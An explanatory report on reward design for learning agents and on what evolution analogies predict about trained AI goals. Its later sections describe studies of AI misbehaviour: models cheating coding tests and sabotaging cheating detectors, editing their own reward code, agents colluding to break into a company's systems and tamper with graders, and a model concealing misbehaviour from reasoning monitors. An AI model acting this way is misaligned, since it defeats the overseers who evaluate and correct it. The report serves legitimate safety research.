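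The same thing happens on a loop. If three places have potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.95, the steps of one lap bring bonuses of 0.475, 0.45 and −1, which add up to exactly zero after discounting. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that for a learner that doesn't discount, the bonuses around any cycle must sum to zero so that the agent can't gain extra reward by going round in circles.

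If the task can end, the designer should give every final state a potential of zero. Otherwise the last term does not shrink to zero, and the bonus may favour one way of finishing over another.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward may make a worse behaviour look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A fixed bonus for an action has no guarantee because it raises the estimate for that action alone, and no later step cancels the increase. It may still be harmless if it stays below the override threshold.

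A potential-based bonus fades with experience, so it could not have replaced the permanent dislike of thirst that helped Singh and colleagues' foragers. The theorem also assumes that the designer adds the bonus to a reward that already contains the goal. Sony's original reward gave the agent nothing for finishing ahead of other cars, and a potential-based bonus would not have added that incentive.

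### A loop worth more than the goal

A small direct bonus can do surprising damage when the goal ends the task. Suppose that reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, and that the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step along a certain loop, perhaps because the loop passes close to the goal. With γ = 0.95, going round forever is worth

0.1 + 0.095 + 0.09025 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2

A learner standing right beside the goal would therefore do better, by its own reward, to turn away and keep circling.

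In the bird's repeated choice, the size of the bias limited the immediate loss. Here a bonus of 0.1 is enough to forfeit a goal worth 1, because the goal pays once and the loop keeps paying. If G is the reward for the goal, the override threshold for the bonus is (1 − γ)G:

| Discount factor | Largest harmless bonus per step, for a goal worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
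| 0.999 | 0.001 |

Foresight reduced the need for a bias in the theft and investment games, but in this case it makes the learner easier to distract, because a far-sighted learner gives more weight to the endless stream of small bonuses.

Brown University's slides describe a similar problem with teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant place. If the designer adds a reward for staying balanced, the agent may collect more from balancing than it would from arriving. It may then ride in circles, especially if turning towards the destination risks a fall.

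The example also shows an exception to the rule from the first section that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The rule holds when the task never ends, but it can fail when an action ends the task and stops the bonuses. In the example, the designer could fix this by adding 2 to the reward for the step that ends the task. Finishing would then be worth 3 and circling 2, which restores the original difference of 1.

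### Agents that dislike defecting

Sometimes a designer wants a bias that experience will not remove. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave Q-learning agents rewards modelled on moral theories. The agent they call Deontological received −5 whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. Others received the total payoff of both players, a measure of how equal the two payoffs were, or 5 for every act of cooperation.

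Tennant and colleagues had pairs of agents play 10,000 rounds of a game, and repeated each pairing 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. For the agents with moral rewards, these payoffs counted toward the reward only where the moral theory refers to them.

Selfish agents, which learned from their own payoff, came to defect against everyone. The next table gives the rewards, calculated from the definitions, that each type of agent gets for its two replies to a partner that always defects. It also shows what each type did against a Selfish partner.

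| Agent's reward | Cooperate | Defect | Behaviour against a Selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 | 2 | Defected |
| Total payoff | 5 | 4 | Cooperated |
| Penalty for defecting on a cooperator | 0 | 0 | Cooperated |
| Equality | 0.4 | 1 | Defected |
| Kindness | 5 | 0 | Cooperated |

The Selfish partner exploited all three types that cooperated in 100 per cent of runs. Two of them had rewards that favoured cooperating even with a defector. One was rewarded for the total payoff, which rises from 4 to 5 when it cooperates with a defector instead of defecting too. The other, the kind agent, was rewarded for cooperating whatever its partner did.

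The Deontological agent had no such reason. All its estimates start at zero, and cooperating always brings a reward of zero, so its highest estimate stays at zero. Defecting against a defector also brings zero, so the two actions tie exactly. The agent's choice must then depend on something outside its reward, probably how the program breaks ties. A designer who wrote this rule to produce conditional cooperation would have got an unconditional cooperator by accident.

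Only the equality reward protected an agent from exploitation, because defecting back makes the payoffs equal again. But mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, so two equality agents ended up defecting in half of the runs. Equality agents also exploited the cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, though with longer training they slowly learned to cooperate. An agent with an equal mixture of the equality and kindness rewards behaved like the purely kind one, and Selfish partners exploited it just as easily.

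### What the norm costs

Once learning had settled, a cooperator paired with a Selfish agent earned 1 per round, while its partner earned 4. The cooperator would have earned 2 if it had defected too. Two cooperators earned 3 each, compared with 2 each for two Selfish agents.

If a share m of the population cooperates and agents meet at random, cooperators average 1 + 2m and Selfish agents 2 + 2m. Selfish agents always earn 1 more, so selection on individual payoff would remove the moral reward. Yet agents earn 3 each in a population of cooperators and only 2 each in a Selfish population. A designer who controls every agent, or at least keeps exploiters out, can therefore keep the moral reward. The shared reward networks in Wang and colleagues' simulations worked for much the same reason.

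Agents gave up less reward by following the norm in other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, which is the worst outcome for both. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 2. Selfish partners exploited the cooperative types in 56 to 57 per cent of runs and cooperated with them in the rest, so the cooperators averaged about 2.9 per round and the Selfish agents about 4.6. But even a selfish player does better by cooperating when its partner defects, since it gets 2 instead of 1. The cooperators therefore gave up reward only when their partner cooperated, because they got 4 when defecting would have given them 5.

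In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each agent 5, and defecting alone gives the defector 4. Selfish agents still exploited some cooperators in up to 43 per cent of runs, to their own disadvantage. All agents began by choosing at random, and against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both yield 3 on average in this game and in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The Selfish agents' near-even results may simply reflect which action happened to do better early on.

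### When norm-followers choose their partners

An agent can also earn its reward by choosing its partners. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents in one population, eight of one type and one of each of eight other types. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent picked a partner and the pair played a single round. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

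When Deontological agents were in the majority, they learned to pick the most antisocial partners available, such as agents that were rewarded for every defection. These partners exploited them repeatedly. The Deontological agents generally earned the lowest payoff of all the types.

They did this to avoid breaking their own rule. The agents chose at random in 5 per cent of games, so even one that had learned never to defect did so by accident in 2.5 per cent. Defecting broke the rule only if the partner had cooperated last time. With such a partner, each accident brought a penalty of 5, or an average of 0.125 per game. The agent therefore gave up a payoff of about 3 per game to avoid an average penalty of 0.125.

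Tennant and colleagues found that smaller penalties did not change the overall results. This makes sense because the agent's reward consisted only of the penalty. Penalties of 5 and 0.5 are both worse than zero, so no override threshold applies. If the designer had added the penalty to the payoff instead, giving up 3 to save 0.125 would have lowered the agent's total reward.

Anyone who monitored only the reward would have missed the failure. The Deontological agents received high levels of their own moral reward in many populations, especially where their type was in the majority. The kind agents and those rewarded for the total payoff did better for the group. When either of those types was in the majority, about 70 per cent of players were cooperating by the end, compared with 60 per cent when Deontological agents were in the majority.

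### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the same approach to a language model, fine-tuning it with the moral rewards on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model that had already learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it this way. The model trained on the Deontological reward transferred its strategy to four other games with the same simple structure better than the model trained on the total payoff did.

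In some of these training runs, the partner played tit-for-tat. Against that partner, steady cooperation earns 3 per round and steady defection soon earns only 1, so following the norm doesn't reduce the model's payoff. A model can learn to cooperate there without learning to cooperate when doing so would lower its payoff. *MoralReason* (2025) raises a different objection, that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had generalised, particularly after so many training steps.

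Another approach trains the model on answers instead of a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and for a morally motivated one in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. The calculation assumed fixed beliefs about what other players would do. If real partners behave differently, those choices may no longer be the best ones for the preference they were calculated from, much as inherited action values failed when Damoulas and colleagues reversed the effects of the actions.

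Instructions alone seem to give a weak bias. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when the moral action reduced their own payoff. In this report's terms, any bias they had towards the moral action was often below the override threshold.

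### Letting a program search for the reward

Mathewson argues that writing rewards by hand will not scale to the variety of tasks in the real world. One alternative is to search for rewards automatically, as Singh and colleagues did in 2009 by trying every reward on a coarse list. Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) replaced the list with genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs by varying the more successful ones. Each program was a reward function, scored by how much agents using it ate over a lifetime, averaged over many versions of the grid with food and water.

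Given the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, the search found a better reward than the best on Singh and colleagues' list, because it could choose values between the listed ones. Adding the agent's position improved the reward slightly. When Niekum added two or four irrelevant random numbers, the search soon stopped using them and slowed only a little. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggested that such searches would be most useful when agents face many different environments, conditions change, or lives are short. The simulations of evolved biases point to the same circumstances.

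More recent systems use language models to write the reward. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe two earlier examples. Eureka has a language model write reward code, trains an agent on it, and uses the training results to revise the code. Motif builds a reward from a language model's feedback.

Habitats has no fixed task. It keeps a population of rewards, each a short Python program paired with an agent trained on it. In each generation, it tests every agent under every reward. A reward survives only if its agent does better at it than every other agent and an agent acting at random. One language model then uses the results to pick parent rewards and describe a new behaviour to aim for, and another writes the code for the new reward.

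Bolouri and colleagues ran the system three times in each of four simulated environments, including a card game and one with a two-legged running "cheetah". Under different evolved rewards, the cheetah learned to gallop backwards, crawl or jump on the spot. The final populations averaged 0.38 on a measure of how differently the agents performed across the rewards, compared with 0.22 without the planning model.

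They also tested whether the evolved behaviours were useful on ten new card tasks. A learner that could switch among 15 of the evolved agents, trained for 10,000 episodes, beat agents trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in about 62 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 53 per cent when the evolved agents came from the version without a planner. If each of the three runs supplied ten comparisons, this difference of about nine percentage points amounts to two or three comparisons out of 30, which is weak evidence that the planner helped.

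### When the score is wrong

A search can only find rewards that do well by the score it uses. Niekum's score counted the steps on which an agent was fed. If the designer had also cared about thirst, the search would still have rejected rewards that made agents drink more, because those agents ate less. A longer search would only have rejected them more reliably.

A longer search is also more likely to find a flaw in the score. Suppose one candidate reward in a thousand leads its agent to exploit such a flaw, and doing so scores higher than any other behaviour. A designer who tries ten random candidates has a 1 per cent chance of including such a reward and therefore choosing it. With 3,240 candidates, the number in Singh and colleagues' first search, the chance is 96 per cent.

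The way each method can fail depends on where the judgement enters. Eureka revises its code based on training results, so a misleading measure of those results would misdirect the next revision. In Motif, a language model's mistakes can enter the reward directly. Habitats has no goal that could be mistaken, but its test for survival establishes only that an agent can learn the reward and that no other agent in the population does better at it. A reward for exploiting a simulator bug would pass this test as easily as a reward for running.

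Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that outside a controlled simulation, such a system could produce unintended goals or exploit flaws in its evaluation. They recommend independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and a reliable way to stop the system and undo its changes. Independent evaluation helps only if the search never uses the results to choose among rewards, because otherwise the evaluation becomes part of the score.

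### What a designer can check

The designer can calculate an override threshold before training, both for repeated choices and for tasks that end at the goal. The calculation needs the smallest payoff difference the agent is likely to face, because an average can hide cases where the bonus outweighs the difference.

The designer can then test this calculation by changing the payoffs. If the bonus for digging is 0.5, the agent should switch from pecking to digging when pecking's advantage drops below 0.5. If it switches at a different point, or not at all, the designer has misunderstood either the reward or the learner. The agent has to keep learning during this test, because its behaviour will stay the same whatever the reward once training stops, and this could easily be mistaken for a strong bias.

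For an agent that will deal with others, the designer should include partners that learn to maximise their own payoff, partners that already know the agent's rule, and a choice of whom to play with. The designer should also record payoffs separately from rewards. Listing every situation the agent might face and looking for ties can help too, and would have exposed the gap in the Deontological reward.

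One possible repair is to add the agent's own payoff to the penalty, and Tennant and colleagues suggest studying rewards that combine selfish and moral aims. In their first prisoner's dilemma, the immediate rewards would be:

| Partner's behaviour | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time and does so again | 3 | −1 |
| Defected last time and does so again | 1 | 2 |

An agent that followed these rewards would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A Selfish partner that always defected would then earn 2 per round instead of 4. A partner that knew the rule might alternate between defecting and cooperating, but it would average 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

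This agent would have its own weaknesses. Two of them could get stuck defecting against each other after a mistake. The agent would also defect on a cooperator, despite the penalty, if the payoff for doing so were more than 8. With the original reward, no payoff could make the agent defect on a cooperator, but it also had no reason to avoid partners who exploited it.

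## Whether evolved rewards predict what trained AI systems pursue

A designer can look at the penalty in the Deontological agent's reward and work out when the agent will obey it. Nobody can yet determine a large neural network's aims from its weights, so some researchers have used evolution to predict them. They have done this in two ways that are easy to confuse but lead to different predictions about failure.

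### Two comparisons with evolution

The training comparison likens evolution to the algorithm that trains an AI system. Natural selection kept whatever reproduced, and this produced animals that like sweetness or revenge. A training algorithm that keeps whatever scores well might likewise produce a system that pursues something other than the score.

In the designer comparison, evolution corresponds to the people who choose the reward function, and an animal's lifetime of learning corresponds to training.

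| In evolution | Training comparison | Designer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The developer choosing a reward |
| Reproductive success | The specified reward | What the developer actually wants |
| The inherited reward function | A goal that the system acquires in training | The specified reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the system works out while in use | Training |

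The resolute victim from the theft game illustrates a different problem in each case. Suppose a developer trains a negotiating program and scores it only by the money it ends up with. During training, retaliating against cheats raises the score because the cheats learn to stop, and the program might come to pursue retaliation for its own sake. It would then keep retaliating against partners that cannot learn, even though this only loses money. The training comparison predicts this failure, in which the program pursues something that the developer's code never mentions.

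In the designer comparison, the developer has written a bonus for retaliation into the reward, perhaps 1.2 for an act that otherwise lowers the program's payoff by 1. The program then learns exactly what its reward favours. Anyone who reads the code can find the fault, and if the program is still learning, cutting the bonus to 0.8 will eventually stop the retaliation. This fix is not available for the negotiating program, because it has no such bonus.

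### The case for expecting acquired goals

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the best-known case for the training comparison in 2019. They called the training algorithm the base optimiser, and a trained system a mesa-optimiser if it searches possible actions for those that score well on an internal objective. They used evolution as an example. A plant carries out responses that selection has already tuned, whereas a human brain considers options and chooses among them by its own standards. Those standards differ from reproductive success, as the use of contraception shows.

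Training responds only to behaviour. If two systems have different internal objectives but act alike on every training task, they get the same score, so the score cannot favour the one with the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues thought internal search was more likely to develop when tasks were varied, because one search procedure takes up less room than a separate response to every situation. Dridi and Lehmann's animals learned for a similar reason, since they had too few memory slots to inherit every response.

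A resolute victim that learns by Q-learning is not strictly a mesa-optimiser, because it looks up the highest entry in a table rather than searching. The comparison still works because the victim has a standard that differs from the one that selected it.

Later experiments produced a related failure in trained networks, called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent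 followed it and lost points.

The specified reward was correct in both cases. Throughout training, the coin had been at the end of the level, and following the partner had coincided with scoring points. This is good evidence that training can produce the wrong behaviour from the right reward, but weaker evidence that the agents acquired a goal. The CoinRun agent avoided obstacles, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves, but "keep going right" could still be a flexible habit with no represented aim.

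### What evolution adjusts and what training adjusts

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training work too differently for one to predict the other. He mainly disputes the "sharp left turn", a forecast that AI systems will suddenly gain broad abilities while the methods for controlling their aims stop working. People who make this forecast often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a short evolutionary time.

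Evolution shapes an animal's brain and reward signals, but it cannot pass on what the animal learns, and most of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Pope assumes two brain updates per second over a 20-year generation, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. AI developers instead put most of their computation into one large training run that adjusts the system's behaviour directly.

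In the theft game, selection could change how much a victim liked punishing, but not its learned habit of punishing. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would have changed the habit itself, because it adjusts each of a network's weights in the direction that improves the score.

Pope also disputes the standard example of humans departing from what evolution selected for, which is the use of contraception. On the usual account, evolution trained people in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. Pope instead counts ancestral and modern humans as two different training runs, because each person's brain starts afresh and people today learn in a world that already contains contraceptives.

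If Pope is right, the human case fits the designer comparison better than the training one. People with the same inherited reward learned different behaviour in a new environment. A liking for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit and now also leads them to ice cream. Pope goes further, concluding that human evolution is no evidence of how AI systems will generalise.

He argues that to repeat evolution's failure by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective does not refer to human values, give it roughly billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

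Long written reasoning lacks the disproportion these conditions require, although recent language models can reason at length between training updates. By a common rule of thumb, producing one word or piece of a word takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. A model that trains on everything it writes therefore uses about three times as much computation in training as in writing. Computation is only a rough measure of optimisation, but this is very far from a ratio of a billion to one in favour of writing.

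*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict. If an example stops counting as evidence whenever we understand its mechanism and that mechanism does not carry over exactly, almost every argument from analogy fails.

The disagreement is partly about what the comparison should be used for. A single case in which selection for reproduction produced animals that pursue other things shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is. Pope's account of the mechanism is a good reason not to infer the frequency from evolution.

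### Reward as a cause of behaviour, not its aim

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objects to the assumption that a system trained on reward will come to seek reward. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a system's actions without necessarily keeping a table of their values. The simplest version changes the weights θ after each action a by

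change in θ = α · r · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the system takes action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward r sets how far the weights move. The system doesn't need to observe r, and a developer could delete the reward function after training without changing the system's behaviour.

Turner concludes that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin will probably end up pursuing the goal of getting rubbish into the bin, not the reward signal. He calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

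The bird that chooses between pecking and digging shows what is left of a reward bias after this kind of training. If p is its probability of digging, the average push towards digging on each trial is

α · p(1 − p) · (reward for digging − reward for pecking)

A bias of 0.8 is above the override threshold, so training pushes the bird towards digging. The threshold matters only during training. Afterwards, the weights encode a strong tendency to dig, but not whether a bias or a better payoff produced it.

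Because of the factor p(1 − p), training also hardly corrects rare behaviour. If the bird digs once in a thousand trials, the average push is about 250 times weaker than when it digs half the time.

Turner himself argues from evolution: selection for reproductive success did not produce animals that care above all about reproductive success, so selecting systems for reward need not produce systems that care about reward. This is a limited form of the comparison between evolution and training, and he agrees with Hubinger and colleagues on it. His objection counts against the forecast that trained systems will seize control of their own reward signal, but it does not rule out other unintended aims.

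Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, when he thought that a system would form other aims before it knew enough about reward to pursue it. Language models, however, learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

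### Choosing a reward for a system that keeps learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, rejects the training comparison for a different reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he distinguishes two algorithms in a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm picks the moves, and an outer learning algorithm edits the inner one. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm, and the brain, including its ability to learn, was the inner one. Byrnes expects people to write an advanced AI's learning algorithm themselves rather than have a search process discover it, as evolution did.

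Developers must therefore choose the reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which changes with experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and reward signals. This resembles the division between learned values and inherited rewards in the simulations of evolved biases. An advanced AI built this way would keep learning from an explicit reward function while in use. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* presents designing that function as central to the unsolved problem.

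*We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives an example of why this is hard. Penalising an AI for lying is the same reward as penalising it for getting caught lying, because no penalty can follow an undetected lie, yet the first sounds sensible and the second sounds dangerous. Suppose honesty earns a reward of 0, an undetected lie 1 and a detected lie −5. Lying then earns more on average than honesty wherever the chance of detection is below one in six. Even if overseers catch half of all lies, the system can learn which ones they miss.

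One of Byrnes's two broad plans in *My AGI safety research* (2025) is to work out how human social instincts operate and build them, or something inspired by them, into an AI's reward. The theft game suggests a difficulty with this plan. A developer would have to decide which instincts to copy, including a liking for retaliation if people do inherit one. That liking may have evolved because it changed how other people behaved, but an instinct that was useful among people of roughly equal strength could be harmful in an AI much more powerful than the people it deals with.

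The designer comparison closely fits the system Byrnes imagines because that system has an explicit reward function and never stops learning. He does not think today's language models work this way. For them, the better comparison depends on how they learn and what they retain.

### Does the system still learn from reward?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. A mistake in the reward function then affects the model only through what it has already learned, and correcting the reward changes nothing until the developer trains the model again. The training comparison is more useful for such a system. If a system keeps learning during use, as an animal does, a flawed reward continues to reinforce the wrong behaviour, but correcting the reward can repair it.

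Most developers work between the two, training a model in several stages with different rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies what happens when a later stage rewards behaviour that an earlier stage discouraged. In its model, copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions for all copies. Copies that took it multiply, and the others disappear.

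Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the rest. A population whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In the long run, a population grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. As with the birds that inherit a preference for digging, shared losses multiply over the generations, so the choice most likely to succeed for an individual can wipe out its whole line.

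Selection in this model changes how often copies take each action. It does not change their objectives or give them a new reward. Brennan and colleagues then consider copies that learn from a count of past results:

share choosing the task = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

The situation has come up n times, and the environment rewarded the task in k of them. Suppose a user asks for a confidential document, and people never reward the agent for sending it. After 100 requests (n = 100, k = 0), the share of copies that would send the document has fallen to 1/102, or about 1 per cent. The developer then moves the agent to a sandbox, a training environment where an automated scorer rewards only completed tasks.

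| Requests in the human environment | Sandbox requests until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox requests until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each request. With a hundred times as much earlier experience, the majority behaviour lasts a hundred times as long, but the first violation takes only about nine times as long to appear. Earlier experience gives much less protection to a learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, as a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 does. The sandbox reverses that learner's behaviour within seven requests, however long the earlier training lasted.

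Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks. They gave each network about 139 experiences of every situation in the human environment, then moved it to the sandbox. One network learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on examples from its whole history. After 21 sandbox experiences per situation, its rate of breaking rules that people had never rewarded breaking was 12 per cent. For an otherwise identical network that trained only on its newest example, the rate was more than 97 per cent after three or four experiences per situation.

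These results show a learned habit, not a biased reward or an acquired goal. The behaviour changed when the environment's rewards changed, and how quickly it did so depended on the learner's memory.

Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment with a language model. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) had already applied selection to a language model in *Survival is the Only Reward*, but their experiment had no conflict between a task and a rule. Their model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, wrote programs to free storage space in a simulated computer network. The researchers kept the attempts that gained space, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. In one line of models, the average space gained per run rose from about 5.2 gigabytes to 18.1 after the first round of fine-tuning, and to 25.6 by the thirteenth version.

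Dodgson and colleagues argue that their method makes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, evolutionarily unstable, because the model gains only the resource its survival depends on. However, freeing up space can still differ from doing what people want, and the model could leave the simulated network too damaged to use. The model's improvement is also not evidence that it acquired a goal, because its instructions already told it to free up space.

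### Does it carry an evaluator inside?

The resolute victim keeps its reward function for life and uses it to evaluate every punishment. A trained network may contain nothing similar. The reward function is part of the developer's software, and although some methods train a second network to predict future reward, the finished system can run without that network. The training comparison would hold fully only if the trained network developed its own evaluator.

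An Anthropic study from November 2025 is among the most informative experiments on this question. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks. These tasks had tests that could be fooled. For example, a program could exit with a success signal before any test had run. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected.

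The model also began to misbehave on tasks that had no test to cheat on. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

The cheating fits the designer comparison, because the developer rewarded passing the tests but wanted working code. The sabotage fits the training comparison better, because it went beyond anything the developer had rewarded.

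In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward function and the cheating were nearly the same in both versions, so the reward alone cannot explain what the model learned. This supports Turner's view that reward acts on the processes already running inside the system.

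This result also limits what we can learn about such models from evolution. The instruction worked because the model had already learned from human writing what cheating usually implies about the person who cheats. An animal in the theft game has no such background, so no instruction could change what it learns from a successful theft.

The sabotage is too broad to be only a habit of fooling tests. The model could have acquired a goal, or it could have learned to act like the sort of character who cheats. To show that it has a goal, the researchers would have to find it pursuing the same end by different means in many settings, including settings where this gained it no reward.

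There is less evidence that models pursue reward for its own sake. In a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and it later edited its own reward code in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. A model's written reasoning is also inconclusive. As Turner points out, a model that mentions getting a higher reward may be pursuing it, repeating a phrase from its training text, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

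An incident in the summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. Brennan and colleagues describe how OpenAI placed about 1,200 AI agents in separate computing environments for a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

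Interest in the grader looks closer to reward optimisation than cheating on a coding test does. But the intended route was closed for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, so the grader may have been the most promising route to a good score. The investigation also recorded refusals, restraint, and cases of agents helping others without benefiting themselves. Brennan and colleagues accept that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour, so we can't count the incident as proof of a biased reward or an acquired goal.

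### How densely does training correct behaviour?

Pope's point that training adjusts behaviour directly is strongest for situations that come up often in training. Even there, the reward doesn't act alone. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on a reward while penalising it for straying from an earlier version of itself. For a choice between two actions, the best policy under this penalty satisfies a formula that Brennan and colleagues give in a slightly different form:

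odds after training = odds before training × e^(γ × difference in reward)

The odds are those of the first action against the second, and γ is larger when the penalty for departing from the earlier version is weaker. If the earlier version would share a confidential document in 1 per cent of cases, its odds of sharing are 1 to 99. The reward for sharing must then exceed the reward for not sharing by more than 4.6/γ before the new version shares the document in more than half of cases.

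This override threshold depends on the model's past habits as well as its reward. A bias in a Q-learner's starting values fades with experience, but here the old habit continues to affect behaviour because the penalty always compares the model with the same earlier version. The penalty can prevent a flawed reward from dominating the model's behaviour, but it can also preserve a bad habit that the developer is trying to remove.

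Training does not correct behaviour in situations it never covers. Brennan and colleagues trained some of their small networks to repeat their own rewarded actions. In situations where people never rewarded the task, these networks always followed the rule, up to the highest task value they had encountered. When the value was twice that high, they broke the rule with probability 0.69 or 0.83, depending on whether they had rehearsed earlier examples. Networks that had learned to predict people's rewards broke it with probability 0.08 or 0.09.

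The networks had just two inputs, so their failure is a habit that generalised badly and not an acquired goal. An agent that weighs the task against the rule in fixed proportions has something like a reward bias towards the rule, and a valuable enough task will outweigh it. To detect such a bias, Brennan and colleagues suggest raising the value of the task while leaving the rule unchanged. But these networks, which had no fixed weighting, also broke the rule more often as the task's value rose, so a rising rate of violations is not enough on its own to identify a biased reward.

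Anthropic's 2025 study found similar gaps in a language model. After the model learned to cheat, the researchers gave it safety training on ordinary chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools. Training on a wider variety of prompts worked better, as we would expect if corrections mainly affect situations similar to those in which they are made.

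More correction doesn't help when overseers can correct only what they see. In another 2025 experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, researchers penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the model kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.
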